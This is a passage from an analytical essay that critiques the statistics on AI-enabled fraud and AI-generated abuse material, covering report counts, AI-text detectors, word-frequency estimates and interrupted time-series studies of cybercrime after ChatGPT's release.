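Even with a more accurate reporting rate, this would not be an estimate of the losses in which criminals used AI. The multiplier corrects for victims who did not report, but not for those who reported without noticing AI. It also assumes that victims who did not report would have mentioned AI as often as those who did. Because the federation multiplies all losses by 7.1, AI's share stays at 4.3%, the same as in the FBI's tagged data.

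The federation's press release, *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026), states that AI-enabled fraud "added another $6.3 billion". That amount is already part of the estimated $148.2 billion in losses, and the calculation doesn't show how much of it victims would have lost even if criminals had had no AI. The phrase "added another" could easily mislead readers on both points.

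### What companies mean by "generative AI"

Companies also make labelling errors, and on a larger scale. American online services must report any child sexual abuse material they find to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), whose reporting form has a box marked "Generative AI". According to NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*, the number of AI-related reports rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025.

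Amazon filed 380,000 of the 485,000 AI-related reports for the first half of 2025. Many people mistakenly took the total to mean that AI-generated abuse images were multiplying. Pfefferkorn, in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, traces the misunderstanding to July 2025, when the *New York Times* published the total under a headline saying that AI-generated images were flooding the internet. A press release for a Senate bill repeated the idea.

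Six months later a Bloomberg investigation, reprinted in The Star as *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026), found that none of Amazon's reports concerned AI-generated material. The company had been checking images and videos collected to train its models against a database of known abuse material, and reporting the matches. It had deliberately set the scan to accept loose matches. When Amazon had people review the year's 1,098,047 matches, they confirmed 4,376, and the company retracted the rest (99.6%) as false positives.

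NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) later broke down the 2025 reports by what they recorded:

| What the report recorded | Reports in 2025 (rounded) |
|---|---|
| Amazon's scans of training data | 1,100,000 |
| Abuse material in other companies' training data | 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-generated material | 7,000 |
| Users uploading images with text prompts to try to generate it | 30,000 |
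| Users applying AI tools to existing abuse files, without prompts | 145,000 |
| Other exploitation, for example through chat | 3,000 |
| AI's role unclear | 133,000 |

AI-related reports rose by about 1.43 million between 2024 and 2025. Scans of training data explain roughly three quarters of the rise. The middle four rows after those scans, 185,000 reports in all, describe offending. How much of the rise they explain depends on how many of the 67,000 reports in 2024 also described offending, which NCMEC has not broken down in the same way. If all of them did, offending accounts for 8% of the rise, and if none did, for 13%. Counting every unclear report from 2025 as offending as well would raise the upper figure to 22%. (The rows add up to about 70,000 fewer reports than the total, so none of these percentages is exact.)

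Pfefferkorn concluded in January 2026 that there had never been a massive increase in AI-generated abuse material and that there were very few reports of it. NCMEC's breakdown, published two months later, partly supports her, since only about 7,000 reports concerned users generating or possessing such material. But reports of AI-related offending more broadly did grow, from at most 67,000 in 2024 to 185,000 in 2025, at least a 2.7-fold increase. An NCMEC official had told Bloomberg that AI-related reports from companies other than Amazon came in "really, really small volumes", which is hard to reconcile with these numbers unless the official meant only reports about training data.

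An increase in reports doesn't necessarily mean an increase in offending, since companies may have started looking. Reports of child sex trafficking from online platforms rose from 8,480 in 2023 to 105,877 in 2025, which NCMEC attributes to a law that made such reports compulsory. The 4,700 AI reports for 2023 are also a poor baseline, because NCMEC only gave companies an option to flag files as AI-generated in October of that year.

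Companies filed over a million AI-related reports that involved no AI-generated material, but they also failed to label most of the reported files that were AI-generated. Between 2023 and 2025, NCMEC's staff labelled more than 158,000 reported images and videos as AI-generated, while companies labelled just over 11,000. If the staff are right, companies identified at most about 7% of these files.

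Pfefferkorn argues that a single box cannot distinguish old material found in training data from new material that a model produced, and asks NCMEC to replace it with more specific options. NCMEC told her that it was working on a more detailed system, but that the quality of reports would still depend on the information companies chose to supply. In the meantime, the total of 1.5 million cannot be used as a minimum for any quantity of interest. A more believable minimum is the 182,000 reports that NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* describes as involving offenders who possessed, generated or tried to generate AI material, though this is a count of reports, not of offenders or victims.

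Counts by specialists avoid some of these problems. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that searches for abuse material, identified 4,512 AI-generated images in all of 2025 and 6,310 in the first half of 2026. The 40% in the title compares six months with a full year; the monthly average rose by 180%. But even a perfectly labelled count depends on how much material the organisation's staff examine and where they look.

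### What AI companies see in their logs

A company that runs a model has logs that victims can't see. They contain users' requests and the model's answers, including requests the model refused and drafts the user never sent. If a fraudster asks for a supplier's email in the style of a particular manager, the company can see that AI was involved without having to infer it from the finished text. It can also see whether the model wrote most of a message or only corrected two spelling mistakes.

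Anthropic used this kind of evidence in a study of 832 accounts that it had banned between March 2025 and March 2026. The share of accounts it rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% to 56%. This is evidence that the mix of banned users became more dangerous, but the number of dangerous users may not have risen. Suppose a company bans 100 accounts in one period, 33 of which are medium risk or higher. If it bans another 33 such accounts in the next period but only 26 lower-risk ones, their share rises to 56%. That could happen because lower-risk offenders moved to another company's model, or because the company's investigators began to concentrate on the worst cases. The share could also rise because serious misuse grew. Distinguishing between these explanations requires the number of accounts in each risk category for each period, along with some measure of how much effort the company put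 into finding misuse.

Assuming the bans were justified, the 832 accounts are a minimum count of misused accounts, but they do not show what share of offenders used AI. To calculate that share, Anthropic would have to know how many offenders used other companies' models, how many ran open-weight models on their own computers, and how many used no AI. It knows how many customers it has, but that figure only helps show how common misuse is among its own users. The number of accounts also does not show the number of crimes, because one account might draft a single email while another writes the software for a thousand break-ins. In most cases the log ends before the crime is complete, so the company cannot see whether a bookkeeper ever received the email or paid the invoice.

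Police and AI companies could together supply part of the missing denominator. Investigators could draw a random sample of confirmed fraudulent messages and ask each company to search its logs for matching text. The matched share would be a lower bound on p for that type of fraud, because open-weight models, deleted logs and reworded messages would all leave some AI use undetected. Companies would have to keep and search users' conversations, which would reduce their privacy.

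### Why counting AI cases cannot give a minimum for C

Even perfect labels would not give a lower bound on AI's contribution. Cryptocurrency investment fraud is an example. According to the FBI, criminal organisations, mostly in Southeast Asia, force trafficked people to run these scams, which involve long conversations with victims. AI can now produce thousands of such conversations quickly. A gang might use it to replace half of its workers, which adds nothing to victims' losses, or keep all of them and reach twice as many people. Individual complaints could look the same in both cases.

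Even if every tag on the $632 million of investment losses is correct, the criminals might have stolen $600 million of it without AI. The tags also leave out any fraud that AI-based payment checks prevented. On the other hand, AI's contribution could exceed the tagged losses, because AI may have added to the harm in cases where the victim did not notice that AI was used.

AI-generated abuse images come closest to an exception. These images could not exist without AI, so a verified count of them is a minimum for the number of AI-generated images that AI has added, but not for the number of additional victims. NCMEC knows of more than 275 direct victims of AI-generated material identified in 2024 and 2025, and in many of these cases the offender was someone in the child's life who had direct access to the child. Without AI, some of those offenders would probably have harmed the same child in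 another way, by editing photographs with older software or by abusing the child in person. Others would have done nothing if the tool had not made it so easy, and a count of victims cannot show how many offenders were in each group.

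## Can AI-written material be counted when no single message can be identified?

Counts of labelled cases include only the AI use that somebody noticed. Researchers can instead run detection software on a large collection of messages to estimate what share AI wrote. The software is wrong too often to determine whether AI wrote any one message, but researchers who know its error rates can correct the estimate.

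### Correcting a detector's count

A detector is a program that flags text as AI-written. Its true-positive rate, t, is the share of AI-written messages that it flags. Its false-positive rate, f, is the share of human-written messages that it flags by mistake. Let q now stand for the share of all messages that it flags. If AI wrote a share p of the messages, then

q = p·t + (1 − p)·f,

and solving for p gives

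p = (q − f)/(t − f).

Suppose AI wrote 10 out of every 100 messages, and a poor detector flags 60% of AI-written messages and 20% of human-written ones. Out of every 100 messages, it flags 6 written by AI and 18 written by humans, 24 in all. Three quarters of the flagged messages are human-written, so a flag is weak evidence against any one sender. But the formula still gives the correct AI-written share, (24 − 20)/(60 − 20) = 10%. With 100,000 messages, random variation would rarely change that estimate by as much as a percentage point.

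But a larger collection doesn't reduce errors in t and f. If f is really 22%, the same 24% flag rate means that AI wrote only about 5% of the messages. Such errors affect the estimate less when the detector is better, but they still matter. Suppose a detector flags 14% of messages and f is 2%. Then p is 14% if t is 90%, and 21% if t is 60%. If t is unknown, setting it to 100% gives the lowest possible value of p, here about 12%.

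Raising f by one percentage point lowers the estimate of p, the share of messages AI wrote, by about (1 − p)/(t − f) points, and raising t by one point lowers it by about p/(t − f) points. The estimate is therefore more sensitive to errors in f when AI wrote fewer than half of the messages, and to errors in t when it wrote more than half.

Nobody knows which of the messages being studied were written by AI, so researchers have to measure both rates on other text. For t, they generate text with language models and measure how much of it the detector catches. For f, they run the detector on text from before November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

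### The study of Barracuda's email

*Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails* (Hao, Tran and colleagues, 2025) used both substitutes to study attackers' email. The security company Barracuda supplied hundreds of thousands of unsolicited and malicious emails it detected between February 2022 and April 2025. Emails from the first ten months predate ChatGPT, so the researchers assumed that people had written them and counted any detector flag on them as a false positive. They also generated a varied set of emails with language models to test what the detectors would catch.

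Hao and colleagues ran three existing detection methods on the collection, and all three showed a steady rise in AI-written email after ChatGPT's release, especially in spam. The main results come from the most precise method. They estimate that language models generated at least 51% of the spam and at least 14% of the business email compromise messages in April 2025.

They call these estimates conservative, which is reasonable because a detector that rarely flags human writing usually misses some AI writing. If this one flagged no human-written spam but caught only 80% of the AI-written spam, a flagged share of 51% would mean a true share of 64%.

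According to the news site DIGIT, the AI share of spam grew continually until early 2024, shot up in March 2024, and has gone up and down since that July. A few very large senders switching to AI could cause a jump in a single month, but thousands of spammers adopting it one by one probably would not. The estimate counts messages, so a sender of a fifth of all spam who switched to AI would add 20 points to the AI share at once. For the same reason, the 51% doesn't show how many spammers use AI.

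Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) reports that the AI-generated messages were more formal than the human ones, with fewer grammatical errors and more sophisticated language. They conveyed about the same urgency, which attackers usually use to hurry victims into paying. Hao, quoted in Wang's *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds* (2025), concludes that attackers mostly use AI to improve the quality of their emails and have not changed their strategies. If so, many of these emails might have been sent anyway in worse English, and AI could be involved in a large share of them while contributing little or nothing to the harm.

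The researchers also found groups of spam emails that were rewordings of one another. Barracuda compares this to A/B testing, in which a marketer sends two versions of an advertisement and keeps the one that gets more responses. But the emails show only that spammers made variants, not that they compared the results. The spammers may have reworded the emails just so that a filter that had blocked one would not recognise the next.

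Barracuda's statement that AI "rather than a human" generated most spam goes further than the evidence. A spammer who drafts an email and asks a chatbot to correct the English could leave the same traces as one who asks for the whole message. The 51% figure also doesn't measure the share of fraud that involves AI, because the collection includes unsolicited email in general, some of which is presumably ordinary advertising.

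More fundamentally, the study covers only the messages that one company's filters caught. Suppose those filters stop 90% of human-written business email compromise but only 60% of the AI-written kind. A 14% AI share among the caught messages would then mean a 20% share among the messages sent. The 14% could instead be too high if filters easily catch rewordings of one template after seeing a few. If Barracuda changed its filters during those three years, as any such company would, part of the trend may reflect those changes. Most recipients were in countries where English is widely spoken. Foreign attackers have the most to gain from better English there, so the figures may not hold for other countries. The figures also exclude scams run by text message, by telephone or on dating apps.

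### Estimating a share from word counts

Two other methods estimate the AI share from how often certain words occur in the whole collection, without classifying individual messages. They rely on language models using those words more often than people do.

The first is a mixture model. Suppose the word "commendable" occurs in 1% of the sentences people write and 10% of those a model writes. If it occurs in 2.8% of the sentences in a new collection, then the model wrote about 20% of them, because (2.8 − 1)/(10 − 1) = 0.2. This is the detector formula again, with the presence of the word serving as the flag. A mixture model combines the evidence from many words. From reference texts, researchers work out how probable each sentence x would be if a person had written it, H(x), and if a model had, A(x). They then choose the value of p that makes the whole collection most probable, which is the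 value that maximises the sum, over all sentences, of

log[(1 − p)·H(x) + p·A(x)].

Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, applied this method to peer reviews of research papers. They used only adjectives, which gave the most stable results. Their reference texts were human reviews from before ChatGPT and AI reviews made by giving a language model the papers and the conference's instructions to reviewers. To test the method, they mixed human and AI reviews in known proportions, from 0% to 25% AI, and the estimates came within 2.4 percentage points of the true share. Among the detectors they tested, which judge one text at a time, the best was off by as much as 11.2 points.

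In real reviews, the estimated share of AI-written sentences rose after ChatGPT's release from 1.6% to 10.6% at ICLR and from 1.9% to 9.1% at NeurIPS, both large machine-learning conferences. The true share before ChatGPT was practically zero, so the method seems to overestimate by one or two percentage points. The estimate reached 16.9% at EMNLP, a language-processing conference, but there were no earlier reviews for comparison. Reviews for the *Nature* group of journals showed no significant rise. Estimates were higher for reviews submitted in the last three days before the deadline, as one would expect if they measure real AI use.

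Liang and colleagues also tried the method on reviews in which ChatGPT had only corrected typos and grammar, and the estimate barely changed. When ChatGPT had expanded a reviewer's outline into full sentences, the method counted the text as AI-written. The 10.6% therefore refers to substantial rewriting. Because it is a share of sentences, it could mean that about a tenth of the reviews were entirely AI-written or that many more were partly AI-written.

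The method's weak point is the AI reference text. Researchers don't know what reviewers typed into ChatGPT, so they have to make assumptions, and the estimate can depend heavily on them. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) cites two mixture studies of computer science abstracts from early 2024, one of which estimated the AI share at 18% and the other at 35%.

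The second method needs no AI reference text. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary*, took the idea from estimates of excess deaths during the Covid pandemic. They used 14.4 million biomedical abstracts from 2010 onwards to measure the share containing each word in each year. They then extended the trend from 2021 and 2022 to 2024 and called anything above it excess. The share containing "potential" was 4.5 percentage points higher than expected. If nothing else made the word more common, language models must have been used on at least 4.5% of the 2024 abstracts.

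Combining words raises this minimum. A group of 222 rarer words gave an excess of 11.1 percentage points, and a separate group of ten common words gave 11.0. Kobak and colleagues conclude that language models processed at least 10% of the abstracts in 2024. The close agreement is reassuring, but both groups rely on the same two years for their trend, so it wouldn't reveal an error in that trend. The kind of word involved is better evidence that AI caused the change. The words that surged during the pandemic, such as "lockdown", were about the pandemic itself, while nearly all those that surged in 2024 were stylistic, such as "delves", which was 28 times as common as expected.

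Holzwarth and colleagues have since shown that such minimums can be much too low. They again use the detector formula. Here q is the share of papers that contain a marker word, f is the share that would contain it if people had written them all, and t is the share of AI-assisted papers that contain it. Nobody can observe t, but it can't exceed 100%, so

p ≥ (q − f)/(1 − f).

In December 2025, for example, 50% of abstracts contained the word "these", where the trend predicted 33%. Kobak's method would subtract the second figure from the first, giving a minimum AI share of 17%. Dividing that difference by 67%, the share of abstracts predicted to lack the word, raises the minimum to 25%, because AI can only add the word to abstracts that would otherwise have lacked it. If researchers look for so many marker words that nearly every AI-assisted paper contains at least one, t is close to 100%,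 and the minimum becomes a fair estimate of p.

The results are 68% for abstracts in December 2025 and 89% for full papers. The estimate for abstracts in 2024 is 31%, about three times Kobak's minimum, though the two figures cover somewhat different collections. A paper counts towards the 89% if a model helped with any part of it, so the figure is not comparable with Liang's share of sentences. It fits with a publisher's mid-2025 survey, in which over 70% of respondents said they used language models to help with writing.

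### Word counts and criminals' messages

Nobody appears to have applied either method to text that criminals wrote. The nearest case is text that their victims may have written. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, studied 687,241 consumer complaints and found that roughly 18% of the text in financial complaints was AI-assisted by late 2024. Chatbots that make complaints easier to write may also raise the reporting rate, which would affect crime figures.

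The methods could plausibly work on fraud. Scam messages are short, but Liang's mixture model works on single sentences if there are enough of them. The main obstacle is a lack of suitable data. An excess-vocabulary study needs several years of dated scam messages from before ChatGPT to establish a trend, and the Barracuda collection has only ten months. Scams also change their subject often, from parcels to road tolls to tax refunds, so researchers would have to separate style words from topical ones carefully. A mixture model would need AI text written to the kind of prompts that fraudsters use, which are even harder to guess than those of peer reviewers. Researchers would also have to build a separate word list for each language in which criminals write. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) shows that this is possible by adapting the excess-vocabulary method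 to Korean.

Researchers who study scams often have to leave the question open. *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (2026) analyzes mobile scam messages using data from Reddit, but acknowledges that it cannot separate human from AI text or quantify AI's influence.

### Why the estimates get worse with age

A detector that worked well in 2023 may miss much of what a newer model writes, so its count could level off while AI use keeps rising. Suppose that AI writes 50% of spam, and a detector catches 90% of it and wrongly flags 2% of human-written spam. It flags 46% of all spam. Two years later AI writes 70% of spam, but the detector catches only 65% of it, with the same false-positive rate. It again flags 46%. Anyone who assumed that the detector still caught 90% of AI-written spam would wrongly conclude that AI's share had not changed.

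AI-written text may already have become harder to detect. Growth in AI-assisted complaints, press releases and job advertisements seemed to stabilise in 2024, and the 2025 study of those texts gives two possible explanations, that people had stopped adopting AI or that the models' writing had become harder to recognise. The fluctuation in AI spam after July 2024 could also reflect changes in detection rather than in the amount of spam, since Hao's detectors had to handle text from new models too.

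Writers can also learn which words suggest that they used AI. Holzwarth and colleagues cite evidence that people now avoid some of the best-known marker words. *LLM Detection as an Intervention* (2026), a study of how users respond to detection, searches computer science abstracts for style words that became popular and then declined. Spammers have a stronger motive than scientists to drop such words if filters start to penalise them.

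Researchers can slow this ageing by generating text with current models each year and measuring t again. That works only if they can guess which models criminals use, and it doesn't account for people who rewrite a model's output. Kobak and colleagues found an excess of 4 points or less for abstracts from Britain and Australia, and of more than 15 points for those from China, South Korea and Taiwan. They note that native English speakers may use AI just as often but be better at removing its odd phrases.

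Liu (2026), in *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange*, looked for an effect of editing in 3.8 million answers on 170 question-and-answer sites. The use of 56 marker words rose about 14% above its earlier trend. Liu also tracked 1,000 lists of ordinary words that had been equally common, and none rose by more than about 7%, so normal changes in vocabulary are unlikely to explain the result. The marker words rose by about 29% relative to the ordinary ones on the third of sites where people edited answers least, and did not rise at all on the most edited third. But the same pattern appeared among answers that nobody had edited, so editing can't explain the whole difference. Perhaps people on sites with careful writers also use AI less, but Liu had no record of who used AI, so the data cannot show whether this is the reason.

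Similar doubts apply to the gap between 51% for spam and 14% for business email compromise. Unlike a spammer with a million recipients, a criminal seeking a large payment from one finance director has good reason to edit the message, which may make AI-written text harder to detect. If the detector catches half of the AI-written text in business email compromise and flags no human text, a flagged share of 14% means a true share of 28%. The gap would still be large, but the detector's misses would account for part of the measured difference.

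Honest people's use of AI also complicates the count. The email security company Mimecast ran a detector on a sample of 200,000 emails, without singling out malicious ones, and found a growing number written by AI. Sublime Security, another such company, observes that most AI-generated content is not malicious, so AI authorship is a poor way to recognise an attack. A fraudster who copies a real bank's AI-written notice and changes only the link has sent an AI-written email without using AI. If filters wrongly classify honest newsletters as spam, the senders' use of AI is counted as spammers' use. Hao's headline figures do not include the AI share of ordinary business email in the same month, which would be a useful comparison. If that share were also about half, the 51% would mean only that spammers had adopted AI about as quickly as everyone else.

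The hardest problem is finding text that is certainly human. Researchers measure f on writing from 2022 or before, but people's writing has changed since, and some people have picked up phrases from chatbots. If that has raised f from 2% to 5%, and a detector with a t of 90% flags 14% of messages, the estimate of p is 11%, whereas the old f would give 14%. The same increase in f matters less for spam, because AI writes a larger share of it. If the detector flags 51% of spam, the estimate falls from 56% to 54%.

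Word-based estimates can be more fragile when they rely on very common words. In one of Holzwarth's calculations, 95% of papers from 2025 contained at least one word from a list of 251. The resulting estimate of 68% implies that about 84% would have contained one without AI. If human authors had absorbed enough of the models' style to raise that share to 90%, the estimate would fall to 50%. Holzwarth and colleagues expect changes in human vocabulary to be smaller and slower than the direct effect of AI editing, but they accept that extending the old trend gets less reliable every year. In their simulation the method came within 2 points of the truth, but the simulation took the human word frequencies as given, so it didn't test for this error.

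Researchers could pay people to write new scientific abstracts under supervision, without AI, but they can hardly do the same with fraudsters. Police who seize a gang's computers might find drafts and chatbot histories that show which messages AI wrote. A few hundred messages of known origin would be enough to check both error rates, though only for gangs that got caught.

### Other figures for fraud

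Security companies have published several other estimates, which differ widely. Hoxhunt's *Phishing Trends Report* found that AI-generated emails held steady at 1% to 4% of the phishing emails employees reported, then jumped to 56% in December 2025 and fell to 40% in January 2026. Teiss' *Hackers using AI to generate phishing emails at scale, says Kaseya* reports that Kaseya found AI-generated content in more than 83% of phishing emails in 2025. BetaNews' *40 percent of BEC attacks are AI generated* reports VIPRE's figure of 40% for business email compromise in the second quarter of 2024.

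| Source | Messages | AI share |
|---|---|---|
| Hao and colleagues | Spam, April 2025 | at least 51% |
| Hao and colleagues | Business email compromise, April 2025 | at least 14% |
| VIPRE | Business email compromise, second quarter of 2024 | 40% |
| Kaseya | Phishing, 2025 | over 83% |
| Hoxhunt | Reported phishing, January to November 2025 | under 5% |
| Hoxhunt | Reported phishing, December 2025 | 56% |
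| Hoxhunt | Reported phishing, January 2026 | 40% |

If employees reported equal numbers of emails each month, Hoxhunt's figures put the AI share for 2025 as a whole below 10%. Kaseya's figure for the same year, 83%, is at least eight times as high. Differences between the companies' customers could hardly explain a gap that large. ITPro's *'AI-generated phishing became the baseline' for hackers last year* says that Kaseya took its figure from other industry research rather than from its own email.

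Hoxhunt's method probably explains why its figures were so low for most of the year. SC Media's *AI phishing, malicious SVGs continues after surge over holidays* lists descriptive comments in an email's HTML, the code that controls its layout, among the signs of AI. Models often add such comments when they write code. A fraudster who asks a chatbot only for the wording and pastes it into an ordinary email leaves no such comments, so t must be low for that kind of use. The December jump looks too sudden to be a general change in criminals' habits. More likely, one or two large campaigns, or a popular kit for building phishing emails, started to use AI-written code.

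None of these figures has published error rates, so they can't be corrected the way Hao's can. Barracuda (2026) noted that *MIT Technology Review* was still citing the finding for April 2025, that models generated at least half of spam, in February 2026. That estimate remains the best measurement of AI's involvement in malicious email, but it is more than a year and a half old, and the models available to spammers have improved a great deal since.

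## Did the harm rise above its expected level after AI arrived?

A detector can estimate how much spam AI wrote, but not how much of the harm would have happened anyway. Another method doesn't require knowing who used AI. Researchers use data from the years before AI arrived to estimate how much harm to expect without it, then subtract this baseline from the harm that occurred to get the excess.

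The best-known use of the method is estimating excess mortality. Suppose about 10,000 people in a country died in the second week of April in each of the past five years, give or take 200. Then a new virus arrives, and 13,000 die in the same week. The excess is about 3,000, which can be calculated without knowing what caused each death. This is a net effect, because it includes people who died of other illnesses because the hospitals were full, and is reduced by the deaths avoided because fewer people were driving. Dividing 3,000 by 13,000 gives 23%, which is the virus's contribution, C, for that week.

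This works because most rich countries register practically every death, and because the expected number barely moves from one year to the next. Fraud figures lack both advantages. Changes in reporting rates can imitate an excess, and the totals were growing fast before most people had heard of chatbots. Losses reported to the FBI rose from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $10.3 billion in 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and by 2025 reported losses had reached $20.9 billion. How much of that is excess depends on how one extends the earlier figures:

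| Assumption about losses after 2022 without AI | Expected in 2025 | Excess | Excess as a share of observed losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| They stay at the 2022 level | $10.3 billion | $10.6 billion | 51% |
| They grow by the same dollar amount each year as in 2020–2022 | $19.5 billion | $1.4 billion | 7% |
| They grow by the same percentage each year as in 2020–2022 | $39.6 billion | −$18.7 billion | −89% |

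The first assumption is hard to defend, since losses had more than doubled in two years. The other two are ordinary choices, and two years of growth is too little data to choose between them. Under one, AI appears to have added a little to fraud, and under the other it appears to have prevented an enormous amount. For the deaths in April, all three assumptions would give nearly the same answer.

The pandemic had also disturbed crime levels in the years before ChatGPT. *Offline crime bounces back to pre-COVID levels, cyber stays high* documents this in Northern Ireland. A baseline drawn from 2020 to 2022 would therefore include the pandemic's effects.

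### Steps and slopes

An interrupted time series is a more formal version of the same comparison. Researchers fit one straight line to the data before a known date and another to the data after it, and test whether the second starts at a different level or has a different slope. The usual equation is

Y = β₀ + β₁·T + β₂·D + β₃·P + ε.

Y is the count in a given week. T is the number of weeks since the series began. D is 0 before the break and 1 after it, and P is the number of weeks since the break (0 until then). ε is the difference between the actual count and the value on the line.

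β₀ is the level at the start and β₁ is the weekly trend, so the baseline, the count expected if nothing had changed, is β₀ + β₁·T, extended past the break. β₂ is the sudden jump at the break, and β₃ is the change in the weekly trend afterwards. The excess k weeks after the break is therefore β₂ + β₃·k.

A technology that people adopt gradually should show up mainly in β₃. A large β₂ means that the count changed at once.

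### The jumps after ChatGPT

*Exposing the Impact of GenAI for Cybercrime* (Luu and Samuel, 2025) applied this equation to two collections of reports, with ChatGPT's release as the break. The first came from AbuseIPDB, a website where server operators report the IP addresses that attack them. The site publishes only the latest 30 days of data, so Luu and Samuel used an internet archive to recover about 464 million reported addresses from between January 2022 and October 2023. The second came from Chainabuse, where people report cryptocurrency scams, and ran from January 2021 to October 2023.

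| | Malicious IP addresses | Crypto-scam reports |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks before and after the break | about 48 and 48 | about 100 and 45 |
| Weekly trend before the break (β₁) | +14,110 | +4.2 |
| Step at the break (β₂) | +1,120,000 | +722 |
| Change in weekly trend (β₃) | −16,670 | +10.2 |
| Expected weekly count at the break | 4.6 million | 950 |
| Step relative to that count | 24% | 76% |
| Excess in the last week | 320,000 (6%) | 1,180 (103%) |

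The last three rows follow from the published coefficients. Both steps are statistically significant, and Luu and Samuel conclude that the data support their hypothesis that the release of generative AI was associated with an overall increase in malicious activity online. They warn that causality "must be interpreted with caution", because such data rarely account for every other possible cause.

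Luu and Samuel also call the later decline in reported IP addresses trivial, at about 16,000 a week against a step of 1.12 million. Over 48 weeks, though, the decline adds up to 800,000, or some 70% of the step, and if it continued it would cancel the whole step after about 67 weeks. The slope change isn't statistically significant, and its 95% interval runs from −35,300 to +1,960 a week, so the data are compatible both with an excess that lasted and with one that had vanished before the series ended. Luu and Samuel suggest that people may have grown more aware of AI scams, or that security software improved, but awareness of scams would do little to change how many machines attack a server.

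The main models also underestimate the uncertainty. Busy weeks tend to follow busy weeks, but ordinary regression treats each week as independent evidence. In both series, the part of one week's value that the model doesn't explain has a correlation of about 0.6 with the next week's. At that correlation, 96 weeks of data give an estimate of an average about as precise as 24 independent weeks would.

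Luu and Samuel reran both analyses with a model that allows for this, adding the price of Bitcoin for the crypto series. The step in crypto reports remained significant, at 700 a week, but its 95% interval now ran from 58 to 1,342. The rise in slope was no longer significant (p = 0.26), although the paper says the findings remain significant. For IP addresses, the rerun gave exactly the same four coefficients as the original. That would be an odd coincidence if the software had really refitted the model, so this check deserves less weight than it appears to.

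The regression for the crypto series seems to have used only part of the collection. Its fitted values add up to about 163,000 reports, while the paper gives a total of 281,115. In a regression of this kind, the fitted values add up to the same total as the data it was fitted to.

### Why an immediate jump is suspicious

If we take the first series at face value, attackers would have had to raise the number of reported addresses by about a quarter within days of ChatGPT's release. AbuseIPDB says most such attacks come from automated software that scans millions of targets around the clock. Attackers might well use a chatbot to improve that software, but the number of addresses depends mostly on how many infected computers or rented servers they control, and a chatbot does not supply those. They could use it to write malware that infects more computers, but that would take time.

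Other evidence points to slow adoption. The study of Barracuda's email found that the AI-written share of spam rose over more than a year after ChatGPT's release. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), which tracks discussions on cybercrime forums, found that talk about AI shifted around the releases of Llama 1, Google's Bard and Claude 2, between February and July 2023. The shifts were in fairly tame topics, such as the quality of chatbots, competition between AI search tools and automated article writing.

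Criminals could also get language models before November 2022. OpenAI was already selling access to GPT-3, an earlier model, and GitHub had paying customers for Copilot, which generates code. ChatGPT made the technology much easier to use and far better known, so we might expect some change in slope. But this does little to explain the pattern in the IP data, where the effect is largest in the first week and then shrinks.

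### Rival causes

The most basic alternative explanation for the IP series is the time of year. The baseline runs from January to November 2022, so it contains no December. If attacks or reports usually increase around the holidays, the equation will count that increase as a step at ChatGPT's release. Statisticians who estimate excess deaths avoid this problem by comparing each week with the same week in several earlier years. Doing so here would require a baseline of at least two or three years.

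The number of reports also depends on how many people are reporting. Companies can connect their security systems to AbuseIPDB, so a large hosting company that joined in December could add many reports even if the attacks didn't change. AbuseIPDB's *Frequently Asked Questions* asks users to report a continuing attack roughly once a day, so one infected machine can produce one report or a hundred, depending on how diligently its victims report it.

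The break in the crypto series has a more obvious rival explanation. FTX, then one of the largest cryptocurrency exchanges, filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, before ChatGPT came out on 30 November. Customers who had lost access to their money had good reason to look for somewhere to complain, and fraudsters could pretend to help them recover it. The data are weekly and so noisy that a break on 11 November would look almost the same as one on 30 November.

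Controlling for the price of Bitcoin does not remove the effect of FTX. The price reflects how attractive cryptocurrency is to thieves and investors in general, and it had no clear relation to the number of reports. TRM Labs' *Illicit Crypto Ecosystem Report* (2023) likewise found that the fall in prices since 2021 had "no meaningful impact" on the dollar value of crypto crime in 2022.

The history of Chainabuse is perhaps the most serious problem. According to TRM Labs' *TRM Announces Launch of Chainabuse, the Multi-Chain Scam Reporting Tool* (2022), the site opened to the public on 18 May 2022 with "hundreds of reports". Luu and Samuel's series begins 72 weeks earlier, and their fitted line implies nearly 50,000 reports before the opening. Most of these must have come from somewhere else. An obvious candidate is BitcoinAbuse, an older scam-reporting site. TRM Labs, which runs Chainabuse,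 announced in October 2023 that it had acquired BitcoinAbuse and combined all previously reported scams in one database (TRM Labs, 2023).

If that is the explanation, the series includes one site's reports until May 2022 and two sites' reports afterwards, and the new site's growth can look like a jump. Suppose reports held steady at 600 a week until Chainabuse opened, then rose by 25 a week as more people heard of it, with no jump in November. The series would be flat for 72 of the 100 weeks before ChatGPT, so a straight line fitted to all 100 would rise by only about 5 a week and reach 937 at the break, when the actual count would be 1,300. The estimated step would be about 360 a week, half of what Luu and Samuel found.

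If the series instead leaves out BitcoinAbuse's old reports, some of its growth may come from BitcoinAbuse users switching to Chainabuse. *Sorting Out the Bad Seeds* (Gomez, van Liebergen et al., 2024) records that BitcoinAbuse began redirecting its users there in early June 2023, and the paper's figures imply that BitcoinAbuse was then receiving about 630 reports a week. If all of these moved to Chainabuse, that alone would raise the fitted slope by about 20 a week, twice the change that Luu and Samuel report. The switch would also lower the estimated step, so it could explain why the excess kept growing, but not why it began.

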